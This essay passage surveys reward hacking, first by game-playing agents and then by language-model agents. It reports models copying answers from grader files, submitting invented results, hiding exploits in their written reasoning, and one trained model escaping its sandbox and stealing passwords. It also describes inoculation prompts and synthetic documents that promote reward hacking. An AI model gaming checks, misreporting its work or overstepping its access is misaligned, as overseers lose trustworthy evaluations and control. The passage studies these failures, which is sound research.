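Two other agents earned reward for things that only looked like progress on a screen. In *Pokémon Red*, a player may take thousands of actions between important successes. To keep his agent exploring, Whidden rewarded it for seeing new screens. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

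This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stopped at a spot in the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept producing screens that the program counted as new. The program already rewarded each screen only once, but the supply of new screens was almost endless, much as players of Nadu could get around Nadu's limit by creating more creatures.

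Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. If the threshold had been too high, different but similar places would have counted as the same. Dharna and colleagues point out that the exploit needed random animation, a reward for novelty and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent that received only a list of objects in view would have ignored the moving petals, but might have found another source of novelty in the list.

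OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent exploited a glitch even though it had first learned from people. In 2022, researchers trained it to imitate the play in a huge collection of videos, then rewarded it for obtaining the items that lead step by step to a diamond. The glitch occurs when a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment. The item then appears in the inventory, although the player hasn't made it. The item can't be used, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way, and without a real table it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe.

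OpenAI had suggested imitation as a remedy for the *CoastRunners* problem, but imitating people did not prevent this exploit. However, an agent that started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not use the glitch. The researchers thought it had a stronger habit of gathering wood and making simple tools properly. Rewarding the agent for using the table, rather than for having it in the inventory, would have dealt with the cause more directly.

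### Rewards that a search can turn against their purpose

All of these trainers used a proxy that agreed with the real goal in the cases they had considered. In Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, there is a formal test for whether a proxy can mislead. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average total under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

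J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In *CoastRunners*, circling and finishing are such a pair, because the score ranks circling higher and the researchers ranked finishing higher.

The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, its reward is hackable, because it would rather clean the attic alone than the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. Rewarding it for both the attic and the bedroom makes the reward unhackable. The robot then never prefers an option that the owner considers worse, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room it is rewarded for.

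This works only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy randomly cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. It averages 0.5 points under both rewards. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. It averages 1.4 points under the owner's reward but 0.4 under the reward that ignores the kitchen. The second policy is better for the owner but scores lower than the first under that reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

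The main result is that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they put all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't change this. Potential-based shaping keeps the policies in the same order, so a reward and its shaped version are unhackable, but shaping therefore can't make a hackable proxy unhackable. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there are always some unhackable proxies that order the policies differently from the real goal, though a trainer may not know how to find one.

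Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A single badly ordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either policy or the difference between them is tiny. Hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers deliberately built faulty rewards for nine settings, and training led to hacking in five. The result shows that trainers can't expect careful wording alone to make a simplified reward safe. They also have to restrict what the agent can do, limit how hard it optimises, or check its behaviour before anyone relies on it.

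### Changing the reward, the world or neither

The researchers' fixes resemble those of game designers. Whidden changed what earned a reward, as Firaxis did when it limited the bonus for cutting down forests. The StarCraft researchers changed the game environment but not the reward, as Bungie did when it made enemies near the loot cave reappear more slowly.

| Exploit | What the researchers changed | What followed |
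|---|---|---|
| Circling in *CoastRunners* | nothing reported | nothing reported |
| Regrowing shields in *StarCraft II* | a patch, not described | agents did the same in 2021 |
| Leaving the battlefield in *StarCraft II* | the world | no new exploit reported |
| Running away in hide-and-seek | the reward and the world | hiders pushed ramps through walls |
| Surfing on boxes in hide-and-seek | nothing; the hiders learned to lock boxes | small teams ran out of time |
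| Watching flowers in *Pokémon Red* | the reward | the agent explored the map |
| Imaginary tools in *Minecraft* | the model that training started from | the exploit did not appear |

Hide-and-seek is the only case where a repair clearly made a new exploit possible, even though the researchers had changed both the reward and the world. It was also by far the longest search, with hundreds of millions of attempts by teams that had to keep adapting to each other. The other repairs may have lasted partly because nobody tested them as hard.

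Game designers usually hear about an exploit from players, who complain about it or publish it. Agents do neither, so the StarCraft researchers had to watch the battles or compare the reward with the win rate, and Whidden had to look at where his agent had stopped.

Like game designers, researchers can keep an exploit they like. Box surfing broke the rules of physics, but it gave the hiders a new problem to solve, and Baker and colleagues counted it as one of the six stages of strategy their experiment produced.

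## Learning agents as playtesters

The researchers who trained agents on *StarCraft II* and hide-and-seek found exploits by accident, but game studios now train agents to find them before players do. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent is useful for this because, unlike a human tester, it has no idea how a game is supposed to be played and so has no reason to keep to the intended route.

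Testers choose a reward, such as points for approaching a goal or reaching a new place, and let many copies of a learning agent play the game. Software records events that shouldn't happen, such as an attempt that ends too soon or a character outside the map, and people review the recordings. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that testing requires two separate abilities, reaching a fault and recognising it. In most cases, agents trained by reinforcement learning reach the faults and people recognise them.

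### Walking through walls

Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts built small levels in the style of a shooting game. One level had a wall that characters could walk through because it lacked collision data. Scripted test characters follow a prepared map of walkable ground, so they went round the wall. The trained agent gained reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, and it learned to walk straight through the wall. Another level had five patches of ground that trapped any character who stepped on them. The researchers found all five by marking where agents were when their time ran out.

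The agents took about 30,000 actions a second, equal to 3,000 people each taking 10 actions a second. At that rate, they would match the hypothetical *Magic* testing team's 8,000 hours in under three hours. But training took between 50 million and 1 billion frames per level, or roughly 230 to 4,600 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

A goal draws agents along the best route and away from the rest of the map. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues therefore rewarded 320 agents only for visiting places that the group had seldom visited. A place counted as new if it was more than 5 metres from every place already recorded. The reward for the Nth visit was

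R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

The first visit earned 0.499 points, the 250th earned 0.25 and the 500th earned nothing. All the agents together could collect only about 125 points from one place, so no loop could yield reward forever. Agents also could not earn reward by watching moving scenery, like the waving flowers in *Pokémon Red*, because the reward depended on position, not the screen image.

The map measured 500 by 500 metres and included climbable walls, lifts and sequences of difficult jumps. In 24 hours, the agents covered about 90% of the places they could reach. Agents that moved at random reached only the places that were easy to get to, although they too could restart from places already visited. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that several cooperating agents covered more of a game than a single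 agent, and did so faster.

Saving every path would have produced far too much data, so Gordillo and colleagues saved a path only if it crossed a boundary the designers had drawn, at a point where no earlier path had crossed. Some saved paths led to faults the researchers had planted, such as a missing piece of wall, and others revealed faults they hadn't known about. One agent got stuck between two objects until the physics software threw it into the sky and out of the map. A separate plot of the agents' routes showed that they could climb a corner where the designers had meant them to take a lift. After the researchers changed the slope of the walls, the lift was the only way up.

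### Looking for the next exploit

Another weakness of agents trained to win is that, as testers, they settle on one good exploit and stop looking for others. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in EA's ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Human testers spend hours looking for shots that the computer-controlled goalkeeper can't handle, and have to start again whenever developers change its behaviour. The researchers trained an agent to score against the goalkeeper using the same controller sticks and buttons as a person. They let it act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements, so that it would find only exploits that people could perform.

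They first trained the agent 20 times from different random starts. In nine runs the agent ended up using a snapshot from the left, and in the other 11 a backhand shot from the right. Developers would have had to fix both weaknesses before ordinary training was likely to reveal another.

After each run, the researchers then recorded the agent's usual type of shot and its average position, and gave later agents no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. Ten runs took 14 hours and produced ten strategies. A longer series of 30 runs took 48 hours, but the researchers discarded the strategies from 11 of those runs because they scored less than 10% of the time. When the researchers first showed their results to the developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents could still use these exploits because the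 experiment ran on an old version of the game.

The rule for excluding old strategies also failed in some cases. At first, the software recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so it missed agents that scored without shooting. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from its average shooting position, so later agents could still earn reward for repeating them.

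People had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey. They also had to check repairs by hand, because two series of runs found slightly different strategies. Suppose a series finds an exploit half the time when it is present, and a tester thinks there is an even chance that a repair worked. If the next series doesn't find the exploit, there is still a one-in-three chance that it remains. If three series in a row don't find it, the chance is one in nine. Replaying the old agent wouldn't show whether the repair worked, because a slight change in the goalkeeper can make that agent fail even if the weakness is still there.

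Agents can also help designers examine rules that few people have played by. DeepMind's *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) applied AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to variants of chess, including one without castling. Such a program can show designers how strong players might use a new rule, but not whether people would enjoy it.

### Language models as testers

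Training an agent on a full game can be slow. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who create computer-controlled characters for games. One engineer's agent could collect only five samples a second and would have needed a couple of weeks to learn anything. Unfinished games also had bugs that stopped training, such as attacks that didn't work. This made agents hardest to train while a game was still unfinished, when testing could have helped most. Language models avoid much of this because they can start playing without training on the game.

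In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues compared TITAN, a tester based on the language model GPT-4o, with the 2019 system Wuji. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) describes Wuji as a combination of reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select and vary the best of a group of agents. Wuji's agents try to balance winning with exploring. Wuji wasn't available, so *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) had to leave it out of its comparison, and Wang and colleagues rebuilt it for theirs.

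The researchers gave TITAN, Wuji and three professional testers tasks from two commercial online games with known bugs. In one game, TITAN found nine bugs, Wuji five and the professionals two. In the other, TITAN found six, but the paper gives two different counts for Wuji, four and two. The professionals completed every task but saw only about a third of the game states the researchers counted, compared with 73% for TITAN and 55% for Wuji. The professionals were new to both games, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

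One bug shows why playtesting agents should try different ways of doing the same thing. Players could use an item from their inventory or with an on-screen button, but the button froze the game. Wuji always used the inventory, which worked, so its reward gave it little reason to try the button. TITAN tried the button and triggered the freeze. However, about 30% of TITAN's alarms were false.

Newer models have done better on some tests, but they still miss many bugs. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on 30 small games with 124 confirmed bugs. The best, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 bugs when it could read the design documents and source code, and 44 when it could only play. The true share of bugs found may be lower, because the 124 include only bugs that an earlier AI tester reported and three professionals then confirmed.

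In November 2026, Maniar and Banatt, two researchers at Riot Games, published *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, which tested four stronger models. They used an unreleased role-playing game, so the models could not have read a guide to it. They planted 48 faults and had each model play every quest with and without its fault. One of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, then checked all the reports, including its own, against the game's code and a list of the planted faults.

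| Model | Planted faults found | Reports made | Reports confirmed | Other faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 | 74 | 71 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 | 67 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 | 56 | 50 | 10 |

Astra missed 17 planted faults. None of its reports proved false, though one remained undecided. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, finished the whole main quest for a median cost of $0.69. The researchers also had a model turn a successful attempt into a script that completed the game in 7.6 minutes without further calls to a language model. A studio can run such a script after every change to check that players can still finish the game, though the script won't look for new exploits.

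These agents received a description of the game's state and gave commands such as "talk to this character", so they could miss faults in the buttons and menus that a player would use. Models that judge only pictures do worse. *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on images in which solid objects sometimes passed through each other. Half of the images contained this fault, and the best model, told to look for glitches in general, judged 71.6% of them all correctly. It caught 82% of the faulty images but also flagged about 39% of the normal ones. If only one image in 100 were faulty, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The researchers recommend such models only as a first filter.

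Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with footage from human testers. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, they had a model examine 19,738 images from 41 hours of play, and half of the bugs it flagged were false alarms.

### Why research set-ups hide glitches

Most research on game-playing agents uses simplified versions of games, which can lack the glitches a tester wants to find. Cook and colleagues report that the best programs for *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, plan the boxes' movements and ignore the character who pushes them. Speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7* change the frame rate in the settings menu during a run, but the researchers knew of no agent with access to a game's settings.

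Agents can also miss exploits that require precise timing. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at about 60 frames a second, but a well-known AI competition based on it let agents choose an action only 25 times a second, so they couldn't reliably perform a trick that depends on one exact frame. EA accepted a similar limit in *NHL 26* because it wanted to find exploits that people could perform. Some competitions also used a copy of the game. The *Pac-Man* competitions of the 2010s ran on a researcher's reimplementation, so no agent could reach the original's famous broken final screen.

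Cook and colleagues then tried to get an agent to perform the spike jump from *Celeste* in a small training game for speedrunners. They first added code to the game. They could program the jump by hand with simulated button presses, but they couldn't restore saved states, which a search depends on.

Their next program worked from outside the game, through a tool for writing tool-assisted speedruns. It generated random lists of button presses, played each one from the start of a test level and scored the result. It found the spike jump after a short series of runs, without any learning. To make the search smaller, it added button presses only on every fifth frame. The game has six buttons, which allow 64 combinations on each frame. Over 30 frames, that makes about 10⁵⁴ possible sequences, but only about 69 billion if the program chooses on every fifth frame. However, the program would miss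 a trick that needed a press on one of the frames in between.

A third program could step forwards and backwards through a game one frame at a time. The researchers ran it on three other games without altering them, but report no new glitches.

The researchers stress that rediscovering a glitch is different from discovering a new one. They knew the trick existed and had a level that called for it. To make the agent find another way across the spikes, they would have to forbid the spike jump, which is hard because a player can perform it with many timings and with irrelevant button presses mixed in. They suggest rewarding only attempts that finish faster than the known trick allows, or giving the agent levels that nobody knows how to beat.

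### What automated testers miss

The exploits an agent finds depend on what it is rewarded for. Agents rewarded for reaching new places would not have found the faulty reactors in *EVE Online*, because exploiting them didn't require going anywhere new. A tester could reward unusual quantities of goods instead, but would first have to suspect that goods might be the problem. A language model can report anything that seems wrong, but it may miss a rule exploit if each step looks right. In the forest loop from *Civilization III*, each planting and felling followed the rules, and only the repetition was a problem. Most of the faults Maniar and Banatt inserted were broken quests, so their results are weak evidence about rule exploits.

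Agents also can't easily tell which glitches matter. Human glitch hunters know that a glitch may save time only in combination with others, so an agent would have to explore far beyond a glitch to find a use for it. The agent would also have to estimate whether a person could perform the glitch.

These tests also don't measure fun. According to the 2026 survey, any claim to predict players' experience needs a comparison with real players. Bergdahl and colleagues proposed using training time as a sign of difficulty, since agents needed 88 million frames to get good at a simple level and 342 million at one with moving platforms. But training time shows only what is hard for agents. Maniar and Banatt instructed one agent to seek heroic conquest and another to avoid needless conflict. The two reached different endings, but the researchers don't claim that this imitates human players. At *Destiny*'s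 loot cave, agents could have measured the loot per hour, which Bungie already knew, but they couldn't have predicted how angry players would get with each other.

### Testing a training environment

Jiang and colleagues observe that most tests of AI agents assume that the environment works and measure the agent. Their benchmark reverses this. A trainer could do the same before using a new environment, by training a disposable agent on the environment's own reward and saving every attempt that looks suspicious. In a coding task, a suspicious attempt might pass all the tests in far fewer steps than the repair should need, or change files outside the project. In a game like *StarCraft II*, the warning sign might be a rising reward with a falling win rate. People would then review the saved attempts, as EA's researchers reviewed paths that left the map.

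The method suits training environments better than games in two ways. A training environment doesn't have to be fun, so the test doesn't need to measure enjoyment. A game tester also has to guess what players will want, whereas the agent that trains later will pursue exactly the same reward as the test agent.

After finding one exploit, the trainer could stop rewarding it and train another test agent, as Fuchs and colleagues did. With language models, it would be hard to decide which attempts count as the same exploit. Two hockey shots count as the same if they come from nearly the same spot, but two programs can cheat a test in the same way without sharing any code. Fuchs and colleagues leave agents that write text to future research.

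The test agent would need the same tools, permissions and software as the agent that trains later, because a simplified copy of the environment could hide faults, as the *Pac-Man* copy did. It should also be about as capable, because a weaker agent can miss loopholes that a stronger one would find. Trainers would have to repeat the test whenever they moved to a better model, even if the environment had not changed. Adversarial testing, in which one agent tries to break an environment before another trains in it, can miss loopholes for the same reason.

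## Language-model agents that game coding and tool-use tasks

Unlike the boat in *CoastRunners*, a language model reads a description of its task, so it might work out what the designer wanted. But Dharna and colleagues conclude that training on internet text has not removed reward hacking and can make it worse.

### Returning the expected answers

Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders, such as coding problems with tests. Both developers and outside researchers evaluate finished models with the same kind of grader, so one loophole can distort both what a model learns and how good it appears.

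Suppose a task asks for a program that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests use 7, 12 and 31. A program that outputs "prime" for 7 and 31 and "not prime" for everything else passes all three tests without doing any arithmetic, but it wrongly outputs "not prime" for 13. Other exploits end the tests before they have checked anything, or alter the recorded results.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced this behaviour on purpose. They trained the model Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program would fail, and gave it hints about ways around them. Their training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If one attempt in eight uses an exploit and earns 1 point while the others earn nothing, the average is 0.125. The exploit scores 0.875 above that, so the algorithm makes the exploit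 more likely. After only 24 training steps, the models that had discovered an exploit were using one in nearly every attempt.

### Shortcuts on tasks with honest solutions

Most tasks can be solved honestly, so an agent can choose between the honest solution and an exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 models chose the exploit. Each agent received written instructions, some files and a command line, and had 15 minutes. The four families of tasks, which included tracing a fault through server logs and speeding up a slow program, had six steps each. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader that the agent could not access recomputed the answers, and a second program searched the log of the agent's commands for exploits. A run could therefore count as both correct and an exploit.

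In one task, agents had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found the identifiers in a file that belonged to the grader and copied them, using two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the checker never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented figures.

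| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

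The lowest figures are best read as "almost never". The paper lists rates as low as 0.3% for a task family, which doesn't fit its stated sample sizes. Each model attempted ten tasks per family, and at those sample sizes a single exploit would make up more than 1% of the model's results in that family. This discrepancy is far too small to affect the comparison between the top and bottom of the table.

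Reinforcement learning seems to be one cause of that gap. The two DeepSeek models share their design and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from examples, whereas R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times as high. Other parts of their later training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show the same pattern, with exploit rates ranging from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. Thaman also cites Anthropic's models, but this evidence is weaker because the model with the lower rate is newer, and Anthropic may have become better at preventing exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the exploit rate. All the frontier models in that study exploited some tasks, Grok 4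 the most and Claude models the least.

All 13 models gamed the hard tasks more often than the easier ones. The hard tasks had more data, tighter limits and misleading files, but the same loopholes. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 commands, compared with 12 on the easier tasks. Koster's players faced a similar choice between a button and a dangerous monster, and making the monster stronger would lead more of them to choose the button.

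Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needed the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, and rose sharply at five. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman suggests that agents can check their own work until then, and turn to shortcuts when they no longer can. The rate levelled off at six and seven steps, which fits this explanation better than one based on length alone.

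Blocking access to the grader's files and checking each step more strictly cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' standard rates, so it seems to come from a different mix of tasks.

### Loopholes planted on purpose

Thaman's search program worked from a list of known kinds of exploit, so it could miss new kinds. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the loopholes themselves and had the software record every use. They gave agents an imitation file system alongside each of 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and several negotiation games. CCP found its faulty reactors in *EVE Online* in much the same way, by searching for a state that a working reactor could not stay in.

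Twelve models played each game in series of three. A series counted as a case of exploitation if the model used a loophole in any of the three games.

| Planted loophole | What counted as using it | Average rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | opening it | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game's code | exploiting the bug | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| File with the opponent's private instructions | opening it | 17.5% | 60.0% (GLM-5.1) |
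| File that inserts text into what the opponent sees | writing in it | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Average rates across the four loopholes ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behaviour with one loophole was a poor predictor of its behaviour with another. For example, o3 opened the solution file in 29.1% of series but never touched the files about its opponent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly the reverse.

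Harder games again led to more exploits for most models. The researchers made Wordle harder by reducing the number of guesses from six to two, and made the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, harder by adding disks. They also varied how hard the solution file was to find. Two models opened it every time when their instructions gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. A low exploit rate can therefore mean that a model didn't explore, and it might still use a loophole it came across.

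Game designers also hide things on purpose, as Bungie did with the joke in its old loot cave. Like a researcher who plants a loophole, the designer knows exactly what is hidden and can record who finds it. But the designer wants players to find the secret, and players know from other games that searching odd corners is part of the fun, while the researcher hopes the agent will leave the loophole alone. An agent that has read thousands of pages about hidden rooms and puzzle games might reasonably take an unexplained file for a clue, so a planted loophole is a good test of honesty only if the task makes clear that the file is off limits.

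Another drawback of planting loopholes is that it only measures how often agents use the ones researchers thought of. The loopholes that cause trouble in training are the ones researchers overlooked. A model may also avoid a planted loophole only because it recognises it as a trap.

### Whether models know what was intended

In the main test, agents were not told to stay away from other files. The instructions for Wordle mentioned the file system and listed the commands for using it, so an agent that was only exploring could be counted as exploiting the game. Roth and colleagues concede that they can't always tell whether an exploit was intentional, but they give reasons to think many were.

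The reasoning that models write before they act shows that they sometimes recognise a breach of the rules. While playing Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to use a bug in Wordle because doing so would break the rules, but then tried to find where the game stored the secret word. Roth and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

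Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. In most of these rationales, the model presented the shortcut as a sensible way to do the work. One model expected that reading a precomputed file would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Such a model chose the shortcut deliberately, but it may not have thought anyone would object.

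Instructions that forbid exploits leave less room for misunderstanding. When Roth and colleagues told agents to play fairly and avoid hacks and unintended behaviour, all five models they tested this way used loopholes less often, so the models must have been able to tell at least some loopholes from ordinary play. Some exploits remained, and they are the study's best evidence that models act against what they know the designer wants. Pressure mattered less than the researchers expected. Telling agents they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models used loopholes less under pressure.

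Roth and colleagues also call hacking "addictive". In series of ten Wordle games, a model that had used the solution file once almost always used it again. This suggests intent, because accidents don't repeat so reliably. It doesn't require a growing urge to hack, though, since an agent that remembers where the answer is and sees no reason to ignore it would do the same.

Written reasoning can also hide what a model is doing. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four openly available models on coding tasks with a faulty grader. In one version, the instructions prohibited hacking, which delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. When questioned, one of the trained models still identified the exploits as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. In another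 version, the instructions did not mention hacking. There, the two Qwen models concealed or disguised about 30% of their exploits in their reasoning, while the Llama and Gemma models did so with nearly all of theirs.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained some models with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. These models learned to exploit the tests while writing as if they were solving the problem, so counting only the exploits a model admits to will underestimate the total.

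A model may also understand what the user wants but act on what the grader checks instead. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and reports that unfinished versions of several frontier models reason about what their grader will reward without special prompting. This affects the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions can help a model that misunderstood the task but add nothing to what a reward-seeker already understands.

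### Rates in models released in 2026

Developers' reports on newer models give hacking rates from zero to nearly a half, and the rates vary mostly because the tests differ. The most demanding tests use tasks with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives two rates for each model, one with neutral instructions and one with instructions not to hack.

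| Test | Claude Opus 4.6, neutral | Told not to hack | Claude Mythos Preview, neutral | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better than the older model in every column and responded more to the instruction not to hack. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the screen tasks when told not to, which suggests that such an instruction is not a reliable remedy on its own.

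OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. An incident involving the AI-hosting site Hugging Face informed the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its permitted targets 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n, which would be 3% for 100 trials. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

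Rates in ordinary use are much lower. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the Claude Mythos 5.1 responses it monitored, and judged that they were meant to complete the user's task. However, most requests can be fulfilled honestly and offer little reason to cheat. An external tester also saw the model use a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside that environment.

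Exploits can still inflate scores on well-known benchmarks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, tested models in a standard set-up and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.16% of tasks in the first and 82.03% in the second, so roughly one pass in ten depended on something the stricter set-up removed. Cursor found reward hacking far more common in newer models than in older ones, except among GPT models. On another benchmark, where scores reflected access to known fixes as well as coding ability, Cursor's own model had the largest gap between the two set-ups.

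### From exploits to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to behave badly elsewhere. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025 in models that had learned to exploit coding environments. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their training while protecting other aims, though nobody had trained them to do so.

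Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 and their 103 altered problems. They measured misbehaviour with ten scores, eight of which came from conversations that another AI model had designed to provoke bad conduct. The ninth measured whether Llama would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system, and the tenth whether it would invent evidence against a colleague. Misbehaviour rose at the point in training when the model learned to exploit the tests, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to do so.

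Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results with four other models. These learned to exploit the tests in most runs, even when the instructions told them not to, but their wider misbehaviour varied a great deal. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests of misbehaviour. In one of these tests it invented evidence against a colleague in 65% of cases, which accounts for about five sixths of the average. Misbehaviour therefore does spread beyond exploiting tests, but unevenly, and an average can make a failure in one situation look like a general change in behaviour.

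Anthropic researchers later trained a much more capable model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. Qi, Wright and colleagues report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) that in simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It did this even after describing the systems as real. The version from before this training never made such attacks. But when a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, the model seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no research sabotage or attempts at self-preservation.

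Like the 2025 models, this model had learned to exploit its training, but unlike them it misbehaved only where it could expect a reward. The experiments used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. The later result is more awkward for testers, because Qi and colleagues found the problem very hard to recognise from ordinary behavioural tests, which often lack a grader for the model to satisfy.

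### Permission to exploit

As another remedy, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. In one such instruction, Jose and Stastny told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". In their experiment, models trained with such instructions misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack. They note, however, that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit in a separate experiment.

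The instruction resembles a speedrun category's label, which determines whether a glitch is allowed. Nobody concludes that a runner who uses permitted glitches will cheat at other things. Similarly, whether a model that exploits a test is following or defying instructions depends on whether it has permission. Jose and Stastny suppose that models learn to associate reward hacking with general bad conduct from their pretraining text. If so, permission would keep training that strengthens reward hacking from also strengthening bad conduct. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not examine the models' internals to confirm it.

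Permitting exploits during training differs from setting up a speedrun category in three ways. Choosing a category doesn't change the runner, but training changes the model, so the permission affects what the model becomes. A category's rules apply to every run in it, whereas trainers give the permission only during training and hope that the model will behave well without it. Speedrunners also want to see the glitches, while a trainer who permits exploits has accepted that the model will not learn the task from those attempts. Jose and Stastny warn that the permission can also make the model learn the exploits sooner.

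They also tested whether a general belief could replace the instruction. They generated about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair faults, and trained the model on them. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking, even when challenged. After further training on the exploitable problems without the special instruction, its overall misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor the instruction. A speedrunner who hears that a community welcomes glitches can apply this to the next run, but the model's stated approval of reward hacking did not reduce its misbehaviour.

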